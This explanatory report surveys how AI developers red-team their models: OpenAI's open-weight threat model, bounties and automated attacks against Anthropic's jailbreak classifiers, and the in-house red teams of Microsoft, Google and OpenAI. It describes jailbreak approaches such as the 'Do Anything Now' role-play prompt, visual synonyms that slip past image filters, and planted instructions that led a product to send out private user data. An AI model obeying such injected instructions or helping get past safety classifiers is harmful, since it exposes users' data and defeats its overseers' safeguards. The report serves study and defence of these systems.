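Few real attackers resemble the one OpenAI simulated. Zhang based the financial tiers partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. OpenAI's simulated attacker also had the company's own training methods, which no outsider has. A developer that always assumes such an attacker may withhold a model that real criminals could hardly misuse, depriving researchers and security teams of a useful tool.

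For gpt-oss, though, assuming a strong attacker made the argument for release more convincing. If skilled staff using OpenAI's methods can't push the model over the threshold, a weaker attacker with the same model probably can't either. The assumption can mislead only when the strong attacker succeeds. The developer then has to ask how much skill and money the attack takes, and OpenAI left its estimates of future costs for later work.

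Those costs matter because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. A developer of a closed model can start by defending against a realistic attacker and tighten its safeguards if a stronger one appears. An open-weight developer has to consider everyone who might use the model for as long as copies exist. Retraining that costs $2 million today may cost $50,000 in a few years, when attackers will also have better tools and more data.

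The rarity of skilled attackers also offers limited protection, because one of them can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else. Someone who intends no harm could do the same, and METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, so METR did not assess it.

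The argument for assuming a strong attacker is most convincing for removing refusals, which many people have already done to other models. It is less convincing for expensive specialist training, which barely improved the model's hacking in OpenAI's study. A developer could test the model as released, then without refusals, then after specialist training at several budgets, and publish the cost at which the model first crosses a threshold. OpenAI did part of this by reporting separate results for a version with only its refusals removed.

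Comparing a new model with those already available is a weaker defence of a release, because every release raises the baseline. Moonshot said it had cut the hacking material to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own count K3.1 Pro stayed below DeepSeek's model. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of such releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step. If each new model scores three points higher than the best open model before it, and each developer calls the difference negligible, freely available models will have gained 30 points after ten releases.

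## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, tested by staff, paid strangers and governments

A developer that doesn't release its model's weights can put filters around the model and invite people to try to get past them. Anthropic has done this since 2024 with a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers. Its staff, members of the public, hired experts and two governments have all attacked the system, so comparing their results shows how much findings depend on the tester.

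### What the classifiers are meant to stop

A jailbreak gets a model to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's classifiers are separate AI models that screen conversations for forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the user's message and another checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it, and can cut it off at any point. Both learned from examples that an AI model wrote to fit a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. For instance, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

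Most of the tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the assumed attacker is again a novice. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one and needs detailed help with nearly every step, so one lucky answer helps little. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer most or all of a class of forbidden questions.

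They illustrate this with a simple model of a multi-step project. If there are ten steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. With a universal jailbreak, it would be close to 100 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is based on the best contestant in their first test. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook.

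A trained biologist could fill many of these gaps, and Anthropic has caught some people closer to this type. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes covert accounts that hid their location. Even if a safeguard stopped every universal jailbreak, such people could still get the one answer they lack.

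### The invited bounty hunters

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises bounty programmes. It chose 405 of 800 applicants for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. They included professors, professional red teamers and keen newcomers. About 183 of them actively took part over two months.

The contestants received ten forbidden questions and a description of how the classifiers worked. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. An answer passed if it had at least half the relevant detail of one from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, contestants could try again after learning which of their answers had passed.

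Sharma and colleagues estimate that the contestants worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful contestant's reports together answered six questions. The best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers, so many of the answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

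One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had connected the classifiers to the model. The company didn't count the report, although a software fault would have been as useful to a real attacker as a clever prompt.

The prototype was also too strict for commercial use. It refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, and a filter that strict will block many attacks too. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude did without classifiers. Its staff tested this version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. About 86 per cent succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent against Claude with the classifiers. The test used a fixed list of prompts, however, whereas a human attacker can change approach after a failed attempt.

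### A week open to everyone

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on Anthropic's website, describes a seven-day challenge in February 2025 in which members of the public tried to jailbreak the system on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

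Nobody got through in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public succeeded where the invited contestants had failed, even though the average member of the public spent about 11 hours on the challenge and an active contestant in the bounty spent about 26. The conditions probably mattered more than persistence. An automatic grader immediately told people whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether they worked, and that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. The questions also differed from those in the bounty.

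### Higher rewards and four versions

Anthropic went back to HackerOne to test the classifiers it was preparing for its ASL-3 safeguards, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It now has a permanent programme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, that covers models already in use and also checks whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks.

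*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four versions of the system. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round. Contestants again faced eight questions, and the researchers called an attack "high-risk" if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
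|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that checks answers together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version, which also uses Claude's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the strict prototype during the earlier bounty, but contestants found four when Anthropic rebuilt the same basic design with a realistic refusal rate (first row). They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, about as long as the average active contestant had spent on the prototype. Many contestants in the earlier bounty may therefore have given up just as they were learning enough to succeed.

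Cunningham and colleagues report that 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced no universal jailbreak, but this depends partly on the definition. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the one high-risk attack met that definition. The headline result doesn't count it because it didn't work on all eight questions.

The final version may be the strongest of the four, but the numbers are too small to show it. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. At the previous version's rate, they would have produced fewer than two on average, so finding one is not evidence of improvement.

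The third version in the table gives the best comparison between kinds of tester. Bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. According to another footnote, experts outside the bounty did find some, with automated tools and a lot of effort. A company that had relied on the bounty alone would have wrongly concluded that there were none.

An attacker who gets past a classifier may still get worse answers than the model normally gives. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two kinds of attack. Its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and to 32.3 per cent under the other. A novice could not tell which answers were wrong. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

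### Governments with access to the plans

The US and UK government institutes had tested Claude before, including in a joint examination described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. To test the classifiers, Anthropic gave them much more information and access than it gave the bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists early versions of the classifiers, models with every level of protection from none to full, design documents, and records of weaknesses already found. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, while a bounty hunter learns little more than that the attempt failed.

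The institutes found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic responded to one by restructuring the whole safeguard, because blocking that attack alone would have left related attacks possible. The institutes also built a system that improved attacks automatically, and they used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. They found some of the weaknesses before release and others afterwards.

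Inside knowledge and the length of the cooperation probably explain much of the government testers' success. Anthropic says it spoke to the testers daily at critical times and that repeated testing let them find more complex weaknesses. Government staff also bring knowledge of intelligence and national security that most bounty hunters lack. A foreign intelligence service would have similar expertise, but it would have to steal the design documents or work without them.

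It's impossible to say how much of the difference came from skill and how much from access. Anthropic doesn't report how many people the institutes used, how long they worked or how often they failed, so outsiders can't compare their success rate with the bounty hunters'. Anthropic also chose which findings to describe. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute aims to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. It could do both without telling the public whether a particular model is safe.

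### Staff with an automated attacker

By February 2026, Anthropic doubted that its bounties could imitate the strongest attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a goal of developing an in-house method that would outperform "the hundreds of participants in our bug bounty" and might keep the company ahead of state-sponsored teams. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of the roadmap, marks the goal as completed on 6 October.

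Anvil is an AI system in which many copies of Claude attack the safeguards at once and adapt to the responses. The Chinese technology news outlet 智东西 reported the results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one bounty on the biology classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

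Anvil worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, for 24 comparisons. It found a more serious jailbreak than the best human one in 23 and tied in the other. Anthropic put the time at 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Those hours aren't directly comparable with a person's, because many copies of Claude worked in parallel.

In a test on hacking, two outside teams of hired experts did little better than the bounty hunters. They spent over 225 hours and sent more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. They tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11, but Anthropic rejected nine of those 11 because less protected models had done part of the work. Anvil succeeded in all 24, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

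Anthropic's rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a criminal has no reason to follow it. OpenAI had already found that attackers sometimes use several companies' models for different parts of one operation. If that is allowed, the experts broke 11 combinations, and the nine rejected results indicate a risk from real attackers.

Anvil also has advantages that most outsiders lack. It runs on Claude without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic turned those safeguards on for the attacking copies, they blocked 97 per cent of the sessions, most at the first request. Anvil can also probe the classifiers' scores, which an earlier in-house system couldn't do. Anthropic itself built the tool, ran the comparison and graded the results.

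People still added to the variety of attacks. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of both sides' attacks into 54 types, of which 30 appeared on both sides, 18 only among the human attacks and six only among Anvil's. The types found only by Anvil had a higher median score than those found only by people (0.65 compared with 0.38), but a company that dropped its bounty would have missed a third of all the types. An approach that works poorly today may also work better once somebody improves it.

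Variety matters even more when testers are looking for ordinary harms rather than a way round one filter. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public exercises run with government bodies in 2024. One, connected with a programme of the US standards agency NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. Another, run with Singapore's government, tested for bias in nine countries and languages.

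A small expert team would struggle to notice an insult that only speakers of a particular language recognise. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams are often too uniform for this work and rely too much on the developer's own list of harms. That criticism applies less to the weapons classifiers, because Anthropic can write down the forbidden questions in advance and the testers' difficulty is getting the model to answer them.

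### What hours without a jailbreak can prove

If an event never occurs in a given number of independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below three divided by that number. For the prototype bounty, this gives a rate below about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, though the true rate could be far lower.

RAND's levels of attack operation describe the theft of model weights, but they also give a rough idea of how much effort other attackers could put in. The hours in the last three rows assume a 40-hour week.

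| | Hours of work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty | 4,720 | $95,000 paid in total |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | $55,000 paid in total |
| Bounty on Cunningham and colleagues' final version | 1,736 | Up to $35,000 per attack |
| OC2: one professional for six weeks | 240 | $10,000 |
| OC3: ten professionals for three months | About 5,000 | $1 million |
| OC4: 100 specialists for a year | About 200,000 | $10 million |

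If the prototype's true rate were at the upper limit, the lone professional would have about a 14 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and the team of ten about a 96 per cent chance. The bounty is therefore fairly good evidence that the prototype would withstand the lone professional, but almost no evidence that it would withstand the team. It provides practically no evidence about the OC4 operation, which has more than 40 times as many hours as the whole bounty.

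Even this rule is too simple, because some attackers' hours are more productive than others'. It treats 100 people working for ten hours each as equal to one person working for 1,000, but someone who has spent 100 hours on a system knows things that nobody learns in ten. In the second version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find. A crowd could spend thousands of hours on such a system without any one person reaching 100.

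Rewards affect how long people persist. Payouts from the prototype bounty averaged about $20 per hour of work, and most contestants must have earned little or nothing. They weren't paid if they failed, so giving up early was often sensible. A state can pay its specialists a year's salary whether or not they find anything. Criminals also hope for larger sums. The person who used Claude for extortion in 2025 demanded at least $75,000 from each victim, more than twice the highest bounty.

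Contestants also had little reason to improve an attack once it qualified for payment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks, and that the contestants represented only some of the possible attackers. Anthropic later added a bonus for more detailed answers.

In other ways, the tests made the attacker's job easier. Contestants knew exactly which questions they had to get answered, received feedback on their answers and didn't have to hide. An attacker on the ordinary service may lose an account after a few suspicious attempts. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the conversation. A universal jailbreak that takes thousands of attempts to develop is less useful if those attempts expose the attacker.

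The hours spent testing the classifiers don't help where the classifiers aren't running. Anthropic exempts some users from them after checking their organisations and security practices, so an attacker might try to steal an exempt user's account. The classifiers can also be left off by mistake. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the biology classifiers had been off for 11 months in exchanges with the company's contractors. A contractor with bad intentions would not have needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

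Measuring how much effort a successful attack takes is more informative than counting hours without one. In Anvil's hacking tests, the safeguards increased the number of messages needed to complete a task by up to 28 times. For another safeguard, which protects Claude's hidden reasoning from companies that want to copy it, Anthropic measured how many requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded. Improvements raised the number from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. Readers can compare these message and request counts with how many a particular attacker could send.

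For hidden reasoning, Anthropic also compared the tests with what attackers achieved in real traffic, which few red-teaming studies do. As the safeguard improved, the success rate of attempts to extract the model's reasoning fell from 33.8 per cent to zero for Fable 5.1 and from 18.6 to 8.1 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic made other changes during the same period, so the safeguard may not account for the whole decline.

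Costs measured this way go out of date quickly. 智东西 reports that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger version of Claude. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the attacking sessions, so an outsider can't easily use Claude for this, but they could build a similar system on an open-weight model and upgrade it with each new release.

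## Microsoft's in-house red team

Microsoft's permanent in-house red team tests a wider range of AI than Anthropic's bounty hunters and Anvil system, which all attacked one set of safeguards. Microsoft sells language models, image generators, office assistants and other AI products, and the team attacks the most important ones before release. According to Ray's July 2024 Microsoft feature, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team from cybersecurity experts in 2018. At first, the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older kinds of AI. For example, tiny changes to a picture can make an image-recognition system mistake a panda for a gibbon.

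Microsoft got access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In an April 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar recalls that the team's tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked, so it had to start again. The team also had to reconsider who the attackers were. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), he says that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating states and other persistent, skilled attackers. But curious people with no special expertise found many of the most important jailbreaks, and the characters his testers now play include "a teenager with a potty mouth".

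Another group at Microsoft, under Forough Poursabzi, had meanwhile been studying whether generative AI could harm people even when nobody attacked it. The two groups joined forces. The team has since included a neuroscientist, a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist, as well as military veterans and people who have been in prison. Its members speak 17 languages between them.

In January 2025 the team published an account of its work on more than 100 generative AI products. By October 2024 it had carried out over 80 operations, each covering one or more products. The pace rose from 67 operations in 2024, according to DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

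### How the team records a finding

The team describes each finding in five parts. The system is the model or product under test, and the actor is the person the testers imitate. The tactics are what the actor does, from the general approach to the individual steps. The weakness is the fault that lets the attack work, and the impact is the harm that could follow. The table applies this scheme to two case studies from the January 2025 account.

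| | Video application | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | An AI application that processes videos | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | A malicious user | A user in distress |
| Tactics | Find out which services the application uses, upload a doctored video file, and watch the replies for details of internal resources | Hold long conversations as someone who is depressed or thinking of self-harm |
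| Weakness | An outdated version of FFmpeg, a free video-processing tool, with a known type of flaw | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | The attacker could reach internal resources and gain extra privileges | The user's mental health could suffer |

In the video case, FFmpeg ran on the application's own servers. A doctored file could make FFmpeg request any address the attacker chose, including internal addresses that outsiders could not reach directly. The attacker did not need to trick an AI model. The engineers installed a newer version of FFmpeg, which removed the weakness, and ran it without network access, which would limit the impact of any similar flaw found later.

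"Actor" in Microsoft's scheme covers more than threat actors, since it includes the distressed user, who means no harm. Siva Kumar mentions people who turn to an AI assistant after losing a pet or when they feel unwell, and who might get bad medical advice or end up feeling worse. In another case study, the testers played an average user who asked an image generator for pictures of a boss and a secretary without specifying their sex, to see whether it produced stereotypes.

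Companies have good reason to record such failures, which a form designed only for attackers would miss. Air Canada's customer service chatbot described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that did not exist. A customer relied on it, and the airline was held responsible, although nobody had hacked the chatbot.

Ordinary users make the results harder to judge. A tester can see whether an attack on a server revealed an internal address, but two psychologists may disagree about whether a chatbot answered a grieving person well.

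The scheme also doesn't record how often an attack works. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne told CSO Online that the same attack on an AI system might succeed once in 100 attempts, or 90 times in 100. At Microsoft, a separate measurement team then works out how serious the problem is.

### What the team gains from being inside

Microsoft's testers work alongside the developers before a product is released. Siva Kumar says they have tested every flagship Copilot (Microsoft's family of AI assistants) and every flagship model on the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.

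Insiders can also test the parts of a product separately. Microsoft's image developers, who are not part of the red team, did this with MAI-Image-1, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They first attacked the model without filters, then switched the filters on and tried again with Microsoft's own collection of hostile requests. After adding more safeguards, they ran a public benchmark and a separate review of risks to children. The review showed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested pictures of children, so they made the filters stricter and accepted that some harmless requests would fail. Outsiders with only the finished product would have found it hard to tell whether the model or a filter had stopped a request.

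Tori Westerhoff, who runs operations for Microsoft's red team, says on the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that her team designs each test around the data a product can access, the actions it can take and how much people trust it. An assistant that can send email, for example, needs different tests from one that can only answer questions.

In-house testers can also retest a model after developers fix it. Microsoft's red team looked for failures in the Phi-3 language models, developers retrained the models, and the red team attacked them again, over several rounds. Retesting can catch new faults introduced by the fixes, which a single test before release would miss.

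Westerhoff compares her team to an indicator light on a car. The team shows that something is wrong, and other groups make the full diagnosis and the repairs. Her testers report to the product teams, who can still change the design, and their results also inform the company's most senior executives. However, people who also have a product to sell decide whether a finding delays a release.

### What stays inside with them

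Working alongside product teams ties the testers to the release calendar, and Microsoft releases far more than they can test. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The red team runs roughly 100 operations a year, which would cover about one in 25 of these if each operation tested only one. Some operations cover more than one product, but the share would still be small. The team concentrates on new technologies and those that could do the most harm. Product teams assess the rest of their work themselves with guidance and shared tools, which is less independent than a test by colleagues from another department.

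The public sees even less. The January 2025 account contains five case studies, drawn from more than 80 operations. Microsoft's transparency report has a newer example, Copilot Cowork, an assistant that can send emails and arrange meetings for a user. The red team helped to identify the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content and attempts to make the assistant produce harmful material. The developers then ran the evaluations. Microsoft reports that these showed "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't say compared with what. It also gives no success rates, so a customer deciding whether to let Cowork read company mail can't tell how many attacks still got through. The report describes the safeguards more fully. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission in the original request.

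Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed to the same weakness. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes how researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Those researchers worked outside OpenAI, but when an in-house team finds a weakness, competitors depend on its employer to warn them. Microsoft has shared much of its method, including PyRIT, a free tool for automating attacks, but competitors can't learn which attack to try from the tool alone.

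The harm from shared assumptions is harder to measure, because when colleagues all overlook something, none of them records it. Siva Kumar's team expected skilled attackers until amateurs started breaking chatbots. Outside researchers later discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, which Microsoft's customers rely on to see who has read which files. Testers who assume the log is complete would check it for suspicious entries but not for missing ones.

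Inside knowledge then helped Microsoft investigate. A second logging system had captured the activity, and the company searched more than 90 million records without finding evidence that anyone had exploited the gap. Outsiders could not have done that search, and they can't check it either.

### How Google chooses its attackers

Google's in-house AI red team starts each exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). Possible attackers include states, criminals, activists and malicious insiders. The team learns what real attackers are doing from Google's threat-intelligence groups, and what may soon become possible from Google DeepMind. It often works with the company's traditional red team, which might break into an internal system so that the AI specialists can attack from there. Microsoft's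 AI and traditional red teams also work closely together but remain separate organisations.

Fabian and Rosenblatt argue that a model on its own seldom attracts attackers, except those who want to steal its weights. It becomes a target once a product lets it read private documents or unlock a front door.

Google says its testers can't bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. They also can't touch real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They keep a detailed log, which lets the defenders tell the exercise from a real attack and see afterwards what they missed. The team may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. This is a sensible legal limit, but it means the team can't attack through a supplier, as a foreign intelligence service might. The article gives no results from any particular exercise, so readers can judge Google's method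 but not how well its products withstood the attacks.

Fabian (2026), in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, expects AI agents to change some attackers more than others. Extortion groups value speed and volume and can tolerate mistakes. Attackers who pursue one carefully chosen target have more to lose, because a clumsy agent could expose access that took months to gain. He therefore wants red teams to build their own attacking agents gradually, starting with single stages of an attack, such as scouting a network. His distinction is plausible but not a safe basis for planning, since the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had already left most of its tactical work to Claude.

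### Whether red teams neglect realistic attackers

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* argues that AI red teams attack the model alone, overlook easier ways to achieve the same result, and invent attackers without evidence from real incidents. For example, a researcher may celebrate a jailbreak that extracts information anyone could find with a web search. Another may raise an attack's success rate by a few points without asking whether it does more harm. The paper proposes that red teams follow traditional cybersecurity practice by agreeing on a specific attacker beforehand, basing the profile on recorded attacks, and concentrating on weaknesses that are both likely to be used and damaging.

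Microsoft concluded in its January 2025 account that simple attacks often work better than sophisticated ones, and that testers should look at whole systems. Researchers have developed algorithms that calculate strings of odd-looking text to defeat a model's refusals, but the algorithms typically need access to the model's inner workings, which most commercial products don't give. When Siva Kumar's team searched the forums where people trade jailbreaks, it found none of these strings but plenty of hand-written prompts, such as "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to play a character without rules.

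In one operation, the testers combined simple steps to extract private user data from a complete product. They wrote prompts by hand in a language that the model had seen little of in training, and learned which internal functions the product could call. They then planted instructions that made it write a script using those functions. When the script ran, it sent out the data. A test of the language model alone would have missed the attack, because the data and the functions belonged to other parts of the product.

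Microsoft's conclusion rests on experience, as it has not published a trial in which matched teams attack the same products with simple and sophisticated methods. The search of the forums is also weak evidence about the strongest attackers, who don't post their methods on Reddit. Anthropic's results suggest the opposite for a well-defended target, since experts with automated tools broke a version of its classifiers that had held up against bounty hunters. Simple attacks are the right place to start because most attackers use them and they still work on many products. Once a company has blocked them, its testers have to try harder ones.

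The criticism fits published research better than it fits Microsoft or Google. Its main evidence, the review in which no AI red team reported a planning stage, covers only published papers. University researchers often study a model by itself because they have no access to the product around it, and companies don't publish most of their tests. Both companies say they plan around attackers, though the public can't check how realistic these plans are. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires a risk model to guide red-teaming for each of the most dangerous abilities it tracks, and more than 3,000 of the company's engineers have attended workshops on threat modelling for AI agents.

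In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) had already accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. They objected to public claims that it can deal with every risk, which they considered close to "security theater".

Simulating realistic attackers would not be enough for Microsoft's purposes, because its products can also harm people who aren't attacking them, such as a grieving customer or a teenager who asks an odd question. Threat intelligence doesn't describe these users. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends bringing in psychologists and sociologists for such harms, but it also advises ranking weaknesses by how likely someone is to exploit them, which doesn't help when nobody is exploiting anything. Testers need evidence of how people ordinarily use the product as well as reports of attacks.

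### Money for 18 university laboratories

OpenAI has recruited outsiders to attack its models since DALL-E 2, and Microsoft also hires outside help. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming. Another eight firms and government institutes contributed specialist knowledge of subjects such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

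On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced a broader scheme, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company concedes that no internal team can fully supply the specialist knowledge, languages and regional understanding needed to find many of the most serious failures. The red team's 17 languages illustrate the problem, since a speech-recognition ranking that Microsoft helped launch covers 39 African languages alone.

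EXTRA has two parts. In the first, the red team has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some of the laboratories study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Microsoft doesn't require particular results and says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products.

The members include Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington, which received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). NYU (2026) announced a gift of the same size to its Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term dangers of highly capable AI. If all 18 laboratories received that amount, the total would be $450,000. Anthropic has offered bounty hunters up to $35,000 for a single jailbreak, so $25,000 is a modest sum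 for a research group.

Giving the money without conditions protects the laboratories' independence, but Microsoft can't count on them to fill a particular gap. A group might use its gift to study the long-term behaviour of advanced models, which is useful but won't show how Copilot handles a question in Telugu. Money alone also doesn't give researchers the in-house team's advantages, such as access to a product still in development or a model with its filters off.

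The second part of EXTRA addresses the gaps more directly. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts to join its red-teaming when its own staff lack a language, a technical specialism or knowledge of a particular kind of attack. In September it said it was still building the network. These specialists could notice things that Microsoft's employees miss, but Microsoft would still organise the tests and choose the products.

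## OpenAI's outside red teamers, from DALL-E 2 to GPT-6

Microsoft is still building its network of outside specialists, while OpenAI has relied on one for years. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the model's launch, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The experts tested early versions of the model and later ones with safeguards still in development. The company then set up a standing Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2025) said in a February update on its safety commitments that the network included individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations.

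*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company runs external red teaming and gives four reasons for using outsiders.

One reason to use outside red teamers is to discover new risks, which tend to appear when a model gains an ability or a new way of interacting with people. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. A fraudster could exploit this ability, but no attacker was involved here, so a threat profile would not have led anyone to look for it. OpenAI responded with safeguards and tests that detect when the model departs from its approved voice. In the last phase of testing, OpenAI had the red teamers talk to GPT-4o through the iPhone app, as customers would.

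Another reason to use outside red teamers is to test safeguards. OpenAI had tried to stop its DALL-E image generators from producing sexually explicit pictures, but outsiders got past the filters with "visual synonyms", which are requests for something harmless that looks like the forbidden thing. For example, someone who wants a picture of blood can ask for ketchup, and a filter that checks the words of the request won't block it. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it released the system.

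Outsiders also bring specialist knowledge in areas such as medicine, law or regional politics. Scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments and advise on laboratory safety.

The fourth reason is that outside testers are independent, which reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is the hardest of the four benefits to achieve with the paper's method, because OpenAI recruits the testers and decides which version of the model they see. The other three don't depend on independence. For example, a tester who hears her own voice coming out of the phone has found a fault regardless of who pays her.

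### Building a campaign

OpenAI's staff usually draft the plan for what to test, because they know how the model was made and have seen its early results. For each subject, they try to state a hypothesis about who or what might cause harm, and to whom. Outsiders can then narrow or widen the plan.

OpenAI chooses testers according to the subjects it wants tested. For GPT-4, it gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI may also look for testers who differ in age, country, language and level of education.

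Ahmad and colleagues suggest in-house testing where intellectual property or legal problems make outside testing impractical. That is understandable, but a company's most secret systems could then get the least outside scrutiny, and those may also be the systems a state would most like to attack.

OpenAI next chooses the version of the model. The paper describes four kinds of access:

| What testers get | What they can learn | Drawbacks |
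|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model without safeguards | What the model can do before anyone restrains it | It is harder to use and may not show the model's full ability. It also differs from the product, and engineers may have to prepare it specially |
| An unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether it refuses harmful requests, and what later training has added | It is still less protected than the version the public will get |
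| An unreleased model with its own safeguards and those of the surrounding system | Whether filters and other outer layers work | It may lack account bans and other responses to misuse |
| The released product | How everything works together, including enforcement | Users already have access when the testers report |

None of these gives testers the complete system while it can still be fixed before release. The right choice depends partly on the attacker. A model without safeguards resembles what a thief would have after stealing the weights and removing the refusals, while the finished product is what a fraudster with a paid account would face. Early results can also go out of date, because later training may add abilities or remove the faults testers found.

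Testers then receive instructions, which may be to explore freely or to work from a particular threat model. An API lets them automate many requests, the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see, and a special testing page can display several answers side by side. OpenAI usually asks them to report the exact prompts and answers, the type of harm, how severe they rate it, and why.
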